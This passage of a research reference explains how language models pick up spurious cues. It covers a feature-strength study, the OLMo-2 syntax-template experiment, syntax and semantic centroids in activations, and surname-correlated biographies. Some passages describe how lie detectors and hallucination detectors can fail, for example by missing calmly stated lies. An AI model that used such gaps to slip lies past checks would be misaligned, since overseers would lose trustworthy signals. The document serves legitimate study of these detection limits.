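Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended properties. The topics for both classes came from the same list. Each prompt contained a passage and a question about whether it belonged to category X or Y, with no explanation of what the categories meant.

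The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. The study fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y. Separately, it left the model unchanged and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage, and another used only those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

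#### How the study measures the winner

The study converts each probability *p* into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

These are 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose the model has trained on Spanish code and English prose. When it then reads Spanish prose, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the category that contained Spanish. When it reads English code, it gives a probability of 0.8 to the category that contained English. In both cases its answer follows the language:

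| Test passage | Probability of the answer that follows language | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 |
| English code | 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 |
| Mean | | 1.79 |

Language wins this invented contest by 1.79 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A negative mean would be a win for code.

The average can hide a disagreement between the two kinds of test passage. If the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.4, the log-odds would be 6.91 and −0.41. Their mean of 3.25 would suggest a strong preference for language, even though the model slightly favoured code on the second kind. In the study, the median gap between the two log-odds was 1.3 nats, so such disagreements matter mainly when the average is close to zero.

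The study then gives each cue a single number, its strength, chosen so that the difference between two cues' strengths matches the result of their contest as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If language beats code by 1.8 nats and code beats formal style by 1.2, language should beat formal style by about 3.0.

To test this, the study removed one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result.

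| | Fine-tuning | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the predicted margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

A single scale therefore describes most of the contests well. But both cues in each missing pair had already taken part in dozens of other contests, so the test shows only that strengths can predict new pairings of familiar cues. A researcher with a new cue would still have to run some contests to find its strength.

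The predictions do not seem to depend on accidental differences between the passages. Length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A predictor based on the words in the passages was right about 67% of the time, but some of the cues, such as Spanish and English, necessarily differ in vocabulary.

#### Strong and weak cues

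The strongest cues included the language of the passage and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits). Both affect the whole passage. The weakest cues included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) and a writer's references to itself as an AI.

One test made the model choose between two cues, emotional tone and lying. A test passage described the tides in a flat tone, but every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause them. The fine-tuned model put the passage in the unemotional class by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on emotional lies and neutral truths could therefore learn to detect emotion instead, and miss calmly stated lies.

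Making a weak cue more obvious shifted the model's preference only a little. Rewriting passages so that, for example, every sentence was a blatant lie moved the fine-tuned model towards the weaker cue by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of the near-ties but not the clear wins, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. The probes moved by only about 0.2 nats.

The ranking was similar in other models. On 100 of the pairs, the rank correlations between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, the weak cues became stronger under fine-tuning, with a large gain for harmful advice and smaller gains for the others.

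Other training methods mostly led to the same winners. An earlier version of the study, with 21 cues, used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In contests with a clear result, the same cues won as with ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on Lovering and colleagues' definitions and reports a similar bias when a model learns from rewards.

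#### What happens inside the model

For probes, the strength of a cue depends mainly on how much it changes the model's average activations. A short calculation in the study shows why. Suppose that, relative to a common baseline, Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector **a** and English by −**a**, while code shifts them by **b** and prose by −**b**. The two training classes then have the averages

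- Spanish code: **a** + **b**
- English prose: −**a** − **b**

A simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies in the direction from the second average to the first, which is the direction of **a** + **b**. Spanish prose lies at **a** − **b**, so its score is proportional to

(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

If the shift for language has length 3 and the shift for code has length 2, the result is 3² − 2² = 5. This is positive, so the probe follows the language and groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The result is a difference between two numbers, one for each cue, which is why a single strength per cue works so well. The calculation is only approximate for real activations, because cues do not simply add.

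The results of fine-tuning were harder to predict from activations. The rank correlation between a cue's fine-tuning strength and its effect on the activations was 0.63 when the study averaged activations over the passage, and 0.85 when it used only those at the end of the prompt. Planted words and strings were much stronger under fine-tuning than one would expect from the passage averages. The author could not establish why, but thinks a fine-tuned model may learn to attend to a short mark that has little effect on the average. A probe alone is therefore not enough to determine which cue a fine-tuned model will use.

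The results also depend on which layer the probe reads. Language was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones, whereas the presence of an argument was strongest in the middle. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were weak throughout.

#### Naming the intended cue

The study also tested whether an instruction could change which cue the model preferred. One instruction, for example, was to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. The study compared the result with that of a similar prompt that named no cue.

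Under fine-tuning, the answers moved towards the named cue in the large majority of the 1,326 conditions, including most of those where the named cue had been losing. The model followed some of the strongest cues less when the prompt named them, perhaps because they had little left to gain. For lying, naming the cue also moved the 27-billion-parameter model's answers towards it. But the instruction hardly changed the model's representation of the text, as measured by the passage-averaged probe, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced the activations.

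*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar effect when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Simple templated explanations steered the models towards the intended cue, but the models' use of cues unrelated to meaning, such as sentence length, was hard to influence. Instructions and explanations of this kind can also help reduce a model's reliance on a known spurious correlation.

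#### Adding the missing combinations

The feature-strength study, like the 2020 experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, added examples in which the label followed the weaker cue. The effect depended on the number of these examples rather than their share of the training set. The 2020 experiments could not separate number from share because they kept the training set the same size.

The study also added one of the two missing combinations in full to the training data, labelled by the weaker cue, and tested the model on the other. For language and code, this would mean adding Spanish prose with the label for prose, then testing on English code. The model learned the weaker cue well enough to classify the remaining combination in 69% of the 663 pairs. The method consistently failed when the original difference in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved behaviours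 such as lying.

#### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

Reversing the correlation between two cues usually didn't change which one the fine-tuned model learned, but there were exceptions, so a cue's strength isn't all that matters. The model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when one class was confident and sad and the other hedged and happy. Reversing the correlation also changed which cue it learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in parentheses.

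These reversals happened almost only under fine-tuning. That fits the calculation for probes, which gives |**a**|² − |**b**|² whichever way the correlation runs and so predicts no reversal. The two cues in a pair that reversed tended to have related effects on the activations, but many related pairs did not reverse, and the author found no explanation. A researcher with only one pair of cues to test can therefore get a misleading answer by training with the correlation running only one way.

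When the two cues were similar in strength, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything in about 40% of the fine-tuning runs. Its answers then match one cue on half of the test passages and the other cue on the rest, so its average is close to zero, just as it would be if the model gave both cues equal weight. Repeating the training on the same data also sometimes changed which cue the model preferred. Interpreting a result near zero therefore requires several runs and a look at the individual answers.

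#### How far to trust the study

Most of the results come from one small model, and the checks on larger models covered fewer pairs. All the main contests have two classes and a perfect correlation. When six cues competed at once, probes and fine-tuning only partly agreed.

Claude Haiku wrote most of the passages, and another Anthropic model checked them. Proebsting and Poliak found that model-written text contains many stock phrases that predict its label. If Haiku uses a characteristic vocabulary in emotional passages, the comparison between emotion and lying may partly measure how the tested model responds to that vocabulary.

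The author designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work in between, including an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The checks were mainly reading the write-ups, running an automated reviewer, and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers. The author did not review the code in detail and looked at only some of the passages. The author gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

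The study's cues and tasks also limit what we can conclude from it about templates. The cues include questions, commands, passive sentences and complex sentences, but no fixed sequence of parts of speech. Every task is to sort passages into two categories, and a model that has to supply a fact, such as the country Paris is in, may weigh a sentence pattern differently.

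## Sentence pattern and subject area: the OLMo-2 experiment

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of OLMo-2 on statements about real people, places, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. When they put a name into the pattern used for another kind of fact, the models' average accuracy at supplying facts fell from about 93% to about 42%.

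### The training data

The facts come from T-REx, a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia. Each one is an entity pair, such as Paris and France, together with the relation between the two. The model reads a sentence that contains the subject (Paris) and has to supply the object (France). Shaib and colleagues list 24 relations in four groups:

| Group | Relations |
|---|---|
| Locations | country, place of birth, place of death, country of citizenship, continent, capital |
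| Persons | occupation, award received, position held, place of education, native language, religion |
| Organisations | instance of (what kind of thing it is), headquarters location, founder, owner, namesake, parts |
| Creative works | author, genre, director, composer, source work, country of origin |

The final training set has 21,606 examples, with 10,225 subjects and 17 relations. The paper uses "domain" for both the four groups and single relations, but in practice each relation is its own domain. For example, one cross-domain test sentence puts a country and its capital into the template for the "country" relation, although the capital and "country" relations are both in the locations group.

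Each relation has one syntactic template. The one for "country" is a subject followed by a verb, an adverb, a past participle, "to", a verb, a determiner, an adjective, a noun, a preposition and the object. Shaib and colleagues found that most of the templates share few pairs of neighbouring part-of-speech tags. They also kept the wording neutral.

In the terms used for the invented example with 800 names, the correlation strength ρ is 1 here because each relation appears only in its own template. If the 17 relations were equally common, each template would have a predictiveness ratio of 17.

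OLMo-2 comes in a base version, which has had only pretraining, and an instruct version, which has also had post-training. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned both at three sizes (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) to see whether post-training made a difference. They trained each model on the full training set three times in batches of four, for a total of about 16,200 updates, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. During testing, the models always chose the most probable next token.

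### The five wordings

A model could do well on the training sentences by memorising their exact words. To separate words, meaning and pattern, Shaib and colleagues wrote five versions of each template. These are the versions for "country":

| Wording | Sentence | Meaning | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | NAME is generally understood to have a fundamental association with ANSWER | kept | kept |
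| Synonym | NAME is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to ANSWER | kept | kept |
| Antonym | NAME is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with ANSWER | reversed | kept |
| Disfluent | NAME operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under ANSWER | destroyed | kept |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between NAME and ANSWER | kept | changed |

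An in-domain test puts an entity pair into one of the five versions of its own relation's template, and a cross-domain test uses a version of another relation's template. With the template for "genre", for instance, the sentence about Paris uses the phrase "evidently shares an established relationship with", and the expected answer is still "France". Shaib and colleagues also used the five versions to test finished models that they had not trained.

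### The risk measure and its two conditions

Shaib and colleagues define a quantity they call the risk of a model *M* in a domain *d*:

R(d) = E₍p,t,e₎ [ E₍p⁻₎ M(e | p⁻) + E₍p⁺₎ M(e | p⁺) ]

E means an average, and the outer average is over the domain's examples, each with a prompt *p*, a template *t* and an entity pair *e*. For each example, p⁻ stands for the versions that break the meaning (antonym and disfluent) and p⁺ for those that preserve both meaning and pattern (exact and synonym). The formula doesn't use paraphrases. M(e | p) is the probability that the model gives the expected answer to the prompt.

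The name is confusing because "risk" in machine learning usually means average error, so lower is better. In this formula, a high value means the model often gives the expected answer, whether or not the sentence still makes sense. The value ranges from 0 to 2.

According to the paper, two things are necessary before anyone can conclude that a model relies on a link between template and domain:

- the model does well on prompts that preserve the meaning;
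- its risk is much higher in-domain than cross-domain, across the pairs of domains tested.

Shaib and colleagues set no threshold for either condition. Meeting both does not establish that a model relies on the sentence pattern, since a model that had learned to recognise each domain by its words would also do well on familiar sentences and badly on sentences from other domains. To tell the two cases apart, they look at the antonym and disfluent prompts, where a model that relies on the pattern should still do well in-domain and a model that relies on words should not.

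### Results

The table gives the accuracy of the three instruct models.

| Model and test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
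| 13B, cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The paper reports these accuracies, not the risk, but accuracy can replace probability in the formula. For the 1B model in-domain, accuracy averages 0.92 over exact and synonym prompts and 0.57 over antonym and disfluent prompts, so the risk is about 1.49. Cross-domain, the two averages are 0.41 and 0.33, so the risk is 0.74. The gap of 0.75 between the two risks is large and comes mostly from the exact, synonym and antonym prompts.

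The base models behaved much the same way. On exact, synonym and antonym prompts they scored 0.91 to 0.94 in-domain and 0.35 to 0.47 cross-domain. On disfluent prompts they never exceeded 0.28 in either test. Their in-domain accuracy on paraphrases was 0.47, 0.60 and 0.81, in order of size.

In their abstract, Shaib and colleagues put the effect at a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06. The abstract doesn't make clear whether 0.51 is the accuracy that remains or the accuracy lost, but the tables point to the loss. On exact prompts, the six models lost the following amounts when the template came from another domain:

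| | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Base | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

These six numbers have a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the headline refers to a loss of about 51 percentage points. The ± describes how much the six models differ from one another, not how much the result would vary if someone trained the same model again.

The paper's main text reports a loss of roughly 0.40 to 0.60 for every wording except the disfluent one. That range is too high for paraphrases, where the loss was 0.05 to 0.34.

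### What model size and post-training changed

Larger models were not consistently less affected by a template from another domain. The 7B models lost the least and the 13B models the most, with or without post-training. The instruct models lost 0.03 to 0.05 less than the base models of the same size, a small difference compared with the total loss. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning solves the problem.

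In-domain accuracy on paraphrases rose with model size, from 0.53 for the 1B instruct model to 0.84 for the 13B instruct model. The instruct models also did better on these prompts than the base models, by 0.15 at 7B but only 0.03 at 13B. Cross-domain accuracy on paraphrases did not rise steadily with size, so the gap between in-domain and cross-domain accuracy was widest for the largest models.

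The 13B instruct model lost 0.37 on antonym prompts and 0.51 on synonym prompts. Shaib and colleagues suggest, based on this difference, that the model may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. But elsewhere the paper treats a large cross-domain loss as a sign of reliance on the template, so the smaller loss on antonym prompts would more naturally suggest less reliance. The two losses differ by 0.07 or less in the other five models, so the 13B result is weak evidence either way.

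### How the authors interpret the results

Shaib and colleagues argue that the models learned to associate each template with its domain, and that this association can override meaning. Their main evidence for the second claim is that all six models scored within 0.03 of their exact-wording accuracy on in-domain antonym prompts. A model that relied on meaning should treat "have a fundamental association" and "lack a superficial detachment" differently.

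Shaib told MIT that news writing has a particular style, and that a model learns this style along with what the words mean. The researchers don't consider knowledge of sentence patterns a fault in itself, but problems start when the style of one domain appears in another.

Shaib and colleagues also tested whether disfluent prompts would produce correct answers. Accuracy on these prompts was low everywhere, which fits poorly with their example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They take the low accuracy as a sign that the models separate meaning from pattern when a sentence is disfluent. Accuracy was slightly higher cross-domain than in-domain, and they suggest that the models may have overfitted to well-formed sentences in the training domain.

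### Another interpretation of the results (this reference's own analysis)

The conclusions in this subsection are based on the tables and sample errors published by Shaib and colleagues, who do not draw these conclusions themselves. The results raise two separate questions: whether the models relied on the sequence of parts of speech or on something correlated with it, and whether "spurious" is the right word for what they learned.

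#### Which property of the template matters

The disfluent prompts come closest to isolating the sequence of parts of speech, because they preserve almost nothing else. If that sequence alone were enough to identify the domain, a model should score higher on nonsense that follows its own domain's pattern than on nonsense that follows another domain's. Instead, one of the six models scored the same in both tests, and the other five scored 0.01 to 0.11 lower in-domain.

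This doesn't rule out an effect of the sequence. Random words may disturb a model so much that it stops treating the prompt as a fact to complete. The sample errors of the 7B instruct model suggest this happens. Given a sentence in which Massachusetts "cheerfully evaporates within", the model continued with "days of its passage", which is grammatical but doesn't name anything. Even so, the results on disfluent prompts don't support the claim that a model answers from the pattern alone.

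Antonym prompts may do so much better because they keep more of the original sentence. In the "country" template, nine words separate the name from the answer. The synonym and antonym versions each keep four of the nine in place, mostly small words such as "is", "to" and "a". The disfluent version keeps only "to". A model could therefore identify the domain from these words without representing parts of speech.

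Another of the paper's templates fits this explanation less well. Its exact version is "Common knowledge suggests that NAME typically pairs with ANSWER". The disfluent version keeps two of the seven words ("common" and "that"), and so does the synonym version ("that" and "with"). Comparing each template's accuracy with the number of words it keeps would show whether shared words explain the difference.

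A paraphrase doesn't follow the pattern from training, so any difference between its in-domain and cross-domain accuracy must come from another property, such as phrases like "fundamental association" or the order in which ideas appear. The largest models had evidently learned to recognise a domain in more than one way, because the difference was 0.34 in the 13B instruct model and 0.26 in the 13B base model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 in the 1B and 7B models.

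On the other hand, one comparison favours the paper's explanation. Every model did worse with the exact wording of another domain's template than with a paraphrase of it, by between 0.02 and 0.18. This is what one would expect if the models had tied the template to a particular kind of answer. If they simply did badly on unfamiliar sentences, they would have done worst on the paraphrases, which they never saw in training.

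#### Whether the correlation is spurious

A correlation is spurious only if the task is not meant to depend on it, so identifying one requires knowing what the task is. Spain, Barcelona and the Catalan language would all be sensible completions of the prompt "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". As with the earlier prompt about the United Kingdom, the neutral wording does not show which relation is meant.

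In the training data, the template supplies this missing information. A model could learn either of two rules:

- give the answer that went with this name in training, whatever the template;
- give the answer that stands in the template's relation to this name.

If each name had only one relation, both rules would fit the training data perfectly, but the set has about 2.1 examples per subject. Some of the extra examples may simply reword a fact. Where they give a second relation for the same name, the name no longer determines the answer, and the model needs the template. For example, if Catalonia appears once with "Spain" and once with "region", a model that ignores the template can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), while a model that uses the template can bring the loss close to zero.

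The cross-domain test counts only the answer that belongs to the name as correct. A model that had learned to treat the template as an instruction would therefore fail the test, even though the training data rewarded that behavior.

Shaib and colleagues published a random sample of seven cross-domain errors from the 7B instruct model. Four of the prompts are nonsense sentences. In the other three, the answer fits the template's relation:

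| Name | Template's relation | Expected answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | instance of | Spain | province |
| Tarn-et-Garonne | instance of | France | river |
| United Kingdom | country | London | England |

"Province" is a fair attempt to say what kind of thing Catalonia is. "River" is wrong, because Tarn-et-Garonne is a French department named after two rivers, but it is the kind of answer that "instance of" requires. Three examples are far too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show that the model had associated the template with a relation, as Shaib and colleagues claim. They also show that some of the measured loss may come from models using this association sensibly.

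The remaining cross-domain accuracy is just as hard to interpret. The models still gave the name's own answer to 35% to 51% of exact prompts, so they did not always follow the template. But these figures can overstate how often the models followed the name, because different relations can have the same answer. For example, a company's country and its country of origin are often the same, so a model that followed the template would be counted as following the name.

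The paper's central result still stands. The neutral templates all literally mean that one thing has some relation to another, so swapping them changes the form of a sentence but very little of its meaning. This change alone cut the models' accuracy by about half. Anyone who writes training data in which each task has its own phrasing has reason to worry about this effect, whatever it is called.

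The experiment does not settle whether a template can override words that make the question clear, as in the paper's motivating example. A model that has linked a pattern with geography might answer "France" to "What food do they eat in Paris?", where the right answer is "croissant". The word "food" identifies the relation, and the neutral training sentences contain nothing equivalent.

#### The control that would settle it

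The most useful control would name the relation explicitly in a template used for a different relation. The Catalonia prompt could end in "with its country," instead of "with its corresponding", a change of one word. If the fine-tuned model then answered "Spain", it would have relied on the template only because the original prompt gave no better clue. If it still answered "province", it would have followed the template over a clear instruction, and the correlation would be spurious under either view of the task. The researcher would also have to ask for the country in a sentence unlike any of the templates, to check that the model can answer the question at all.

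A control set like the one in the 800-name example would instead show how much of the loss comes from the correlation. With neutral wording, it would work only for names with a single relation, because for other names the sentence would not determine the answer.

An appendix to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* describes a design in which questions about one attribute, such as a person's profession, use a fixed template with a set probability. If that probability is below 1, the data also include questions about professions in other formats, which provide some evidence that the format doesn't define the question. Applying this design to the T-REx facts, with the relation named in words, could show how many questions in other formats a model needs before it stops following the template.

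### How model activations represent pattern and meaning

Shaib and colleagues' explanation requires a model to represent a sentence's pattern separately from its words and meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for such a representation in the activations of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

The researchers collected 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which follow 96 part-of-speech templates. Each sentence has a "syntax twin" with the same template and an unrelated meaning. The twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On average, the two sentences in a pair share only about a tenth of their words. Each sentence also has an English paraphrase and translations into six languages. Language models wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked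 the output for naturalness.

For each template, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activations of sentences that share it to get a vector **S**, the syntax centroid. These sentences have different meanings, so the differences should largely cancel out and leave what the sentences have in common. They also built a semantic centroid **T** by averaging the activations of a sentence's translations, which share its meaning but not its form. They left the sentence under study out of its own averages.

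They then removed the part of a sentence's activations **X** that points in the direction of the centroid:

**X** − ((**X** · **S**) / |**S**|²) **S**

For a two-dimensional example, let **X** be (3, 4) and **S** be (2, 0). Then **X** · **S** is 6 and |**S**|² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) from **X** and leaves (0, 4). This removes the component of **X** along **S** and leaves the rest unchanged.

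Acevedo and colleagues ran two tests on the activations to see what this removed. They trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's template, and they measured how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three most similar paraphrases in the collection. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the activations | Template identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
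|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| the sentence's syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| the sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| another template's syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| another sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the syntax centroid made the template almost impossible to identify and the paraphrases slightly easier to find. Removing the semantic centroid affected only the search for paraphrases. Removing centroids from other sentences had only a weak effect, which shows that the method doesn't just damage the activations in general.

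A second measure separated syntax from meaning less cleanly. It measures whether sentences that are close together in one set have counterparts that are close together in another, on a scale from 0 for unrelated sets to 1 for a perfect match. The similarity between sentences and their syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer when the comparison preserved token order. The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between syntax twins, but removing syntax reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax carries some information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb.

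They found similar results in two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, so they could also see when syntactic and semantic information appeared in that model. The syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the activation vectors very early in pretraining, while the semantic centroids' share grew gradually. If fine-tuned models rely on whichever features are easiest to extract, as Lovering and colleagues proposed, the size and early appearance of the syntactic representation would give sentence patterns an advantage.

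These findings make it plausible that OLMo-2 could link a domain to a sequence of parts of speech even when the words change, but they have limits. All the sentences were short, fluent and meaningful, so the findings can't explain what happens with random words. A part-of-speech template is also only a rough substitute for grammatical structure because, as Acevedo and colleagues point out, two sentences can share a sequence of tags and differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot" they describe the twist. Finally, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers.

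A model can represent a pattern without using it to choose an answer. Acevedo and colleagues did not alter activations while a model was generating text, but they suggest that their centroids could be used to study the correlations found by Shaib and colleagues. To test whether a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model uses the sentence pattern, a researcher could remove the centroid of the "instance of" template from its activations while it completes the Catalonia prompt. If the answer then changed from "province" to "Spain", and removing other templates' centroids had no such effect, the sentence pattern would be the likely cause of the error.

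## Names and attributes: varying the strength of the correlation

In the OLMo-2 experiment, the correlation strength ρ was always 1. Biographies of invented people make it easier to study weaker correlations, because researchers can choose how often people with the same surname share an attribute, such as a birthplace.

### Template biographies

The method comes from *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers by Allen-Zhu and Li. For each person, a program picks a birth date from 67,200 possibilities and a birth city, university, major and employer from lists of 100 to 1,000. The picks are independent of one another and of the name. The employer determines the city of work. The program then writes a biography with one sentence per attribute, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." A model that hasn't read about a person has at most a 1% chance of guessing the birth city,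 so a model that is usually right must have learned the facts from the biographies.

Whether the models could also answer questions about these facts depended on varied wording in the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report that accuracy on people left out of the question training was 9.7% with one biography per person and over 96.6% with five differently worded biographies whose sentences were shuffled.

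A likely reason is that a fixed text lets a model predict "Princeton" from everything before it, including the birth date and the exact wording, while a question gives only the name. Rewording and shuffling break these accidental links and leave the name as the only cue that always comes before the fact. Zucchet and colleagues, who reused the biographies, also consider varied wording crucial for a model to acquire knowledge and not just memorise text.

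Mixing questions into the main training produced over 85% accuracy even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learns the facts from the questions.

### Tying surnames to attributes

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of biography but let facts correlate with surnames. They invented 20,000 people with the same six attributes. A fixed table assigns each surname a value, such as a birth city. Each person gets their surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise gets a value picked at random from the whole list.

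Wang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 versions for each person. Training made four passes over the text, so it included each person's biography about 200 times. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions, using 30 question-answer pairs for each of 5,000 people from the biographies.

#### Detecting invented answers

A model should not state a birthplace for someone it has never read about. To test whether a detector can catch such answers, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names, which created people who do not appear there but have the same surnames. They asked the model for the birthplaces of both groups and tried five detectors:

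- Perplexity is high when the model gave the words of its answer low probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.67, and the lowest possible value is 1.
- Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.
- Window entropy measures the same spread within a short sliding stretch of text.
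- The attention score is a statistic computed from the model's attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones.
- A linear probe learns to tell true from invented answers by their activations.

The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen invented answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

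Some of the detectors performed well when ρ was 0. All of them got worse as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were unreliable. Wang and colleagues also measured how many invented answers a detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the true ones, and this number fell too. They present these results as curves without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

As ρ rose, the models' answers for unseen people matched the surname table more often, which suggests that detection got worse because the models were inferring answers from surnames. A model might also confuse an unseen person with the known person who has the same first name and surname, but that could happen at ρ = 0 too, so it does not explain the decline.

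Detection also failed at high ρ in SmolLM2, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The unseen people in that test were randomly generated, not copies of known people with a new middle name. The effect therefore does not depend on training from scratch or on near-identical names.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the surname with a sentence pattern by tying questions about professions to one fixed template. Without this correlation, perplexity separated true from invented answers almost perfectly (AUROC of about 1.0). Its performance collapsed as the correlation grew stronger, and most of the other detectors also got worse. This result is harder to explain than the one for surnames, because a surname predicts the answer, while the template predicts only that the question is about a profession, which is already clear from the question.

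#### Known people and "I don't know"

Developers try to prevent invented answers by fine-tuning models to refuse questions they can't answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They drew these people's names from the same distribution as the names of known people, so a model couldn't use a name's general appearance to determine when to refuse.

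They then measured two rates, both averaged over the six attributes. Recall was the share of correct answers about 5,000 people who were in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions. The refusal rate was the share of "I don't know" answers about 5,000 people who were in neither.

Both rates fell as ρ rose. Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem. No model can learn the birthplace of someone who is not in its training data, so size could help only by making the model better at identifying which people are in that data.

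The fall in recall is surprising, because a model that had learned only the surname table would give the right value about 90% of the time for a tied attribute at ρ = 0.9. In more detailed tests, a medium-sized model gave almost no wrong answers about known people. Nearly all the lost recall came from replying "I don't know" to questions it should have answered. At high ρ, fine-tuning made the model refuse too often for known people and not often enough for unseen ones.

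In the same tests, when the "I don't know" examples covered only some attributes, the model did not learn to refuse questions about the others. Covering more attributes left fewer examples for each one, because Wang and colleagues kept refusals at 12% of the fine-tuning data.

They also correlated the question template with refusals. Questions about unseen people's professions tended to use one fixed template, while questions about known people used all the templates equally. As this correlation strengthened, the model answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unseen people. A model that had learned to refuse whenever a question used the fixed template would make both mistakes on test questions with varied wording.

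### When a confident guess is an error (this reference's own analysis)

The chance that a person's value matches the surname table has the same form as the chance of a domain's own template in the 800-name example, with the number of possible values, *K*, in place of the four templates. The second term covers random picks that happen to match:

P(match) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*.

Wang and colleagues do not state *K*, but 200 is within the range that Allen-Zhu and Li used. With *K* = 200 and ρ = 0.9, the correlated value has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/200 = 0.9005, and each of the other 199 values has a probability of 0.0005.

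The last column below gives the perplexity of the table's value for a model that has learned these probabilities exactly, if the answer is a single token.

| ρ | Chance that the table's value is right for an unseen person | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

A fact that the model remembers well has a perplexity close to 1. To distinguish it from a guess at ρ = 0, a detector has to tell 1 from 200, which is easy. At ρ = 0.9, it has to tell 1 from 1.11. Detection is possible in principle whenever ρ is below 1, because a model with a perfect memory and exact probabilities would always be less confident in its guesses than in the facts it remembers. At ρ = 0.9, however, small errors in a real model's probabilities are enough to hide the difference.

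#### Why known people become hard to recognise

The same numbers suggest why the models refused questions about known people. At ρ = 0, a model that knows nothing about individuals has an average loss of ln 200, or 5.30, on the attribute. At ρ = 0.9, the surname alone brings the loss down to

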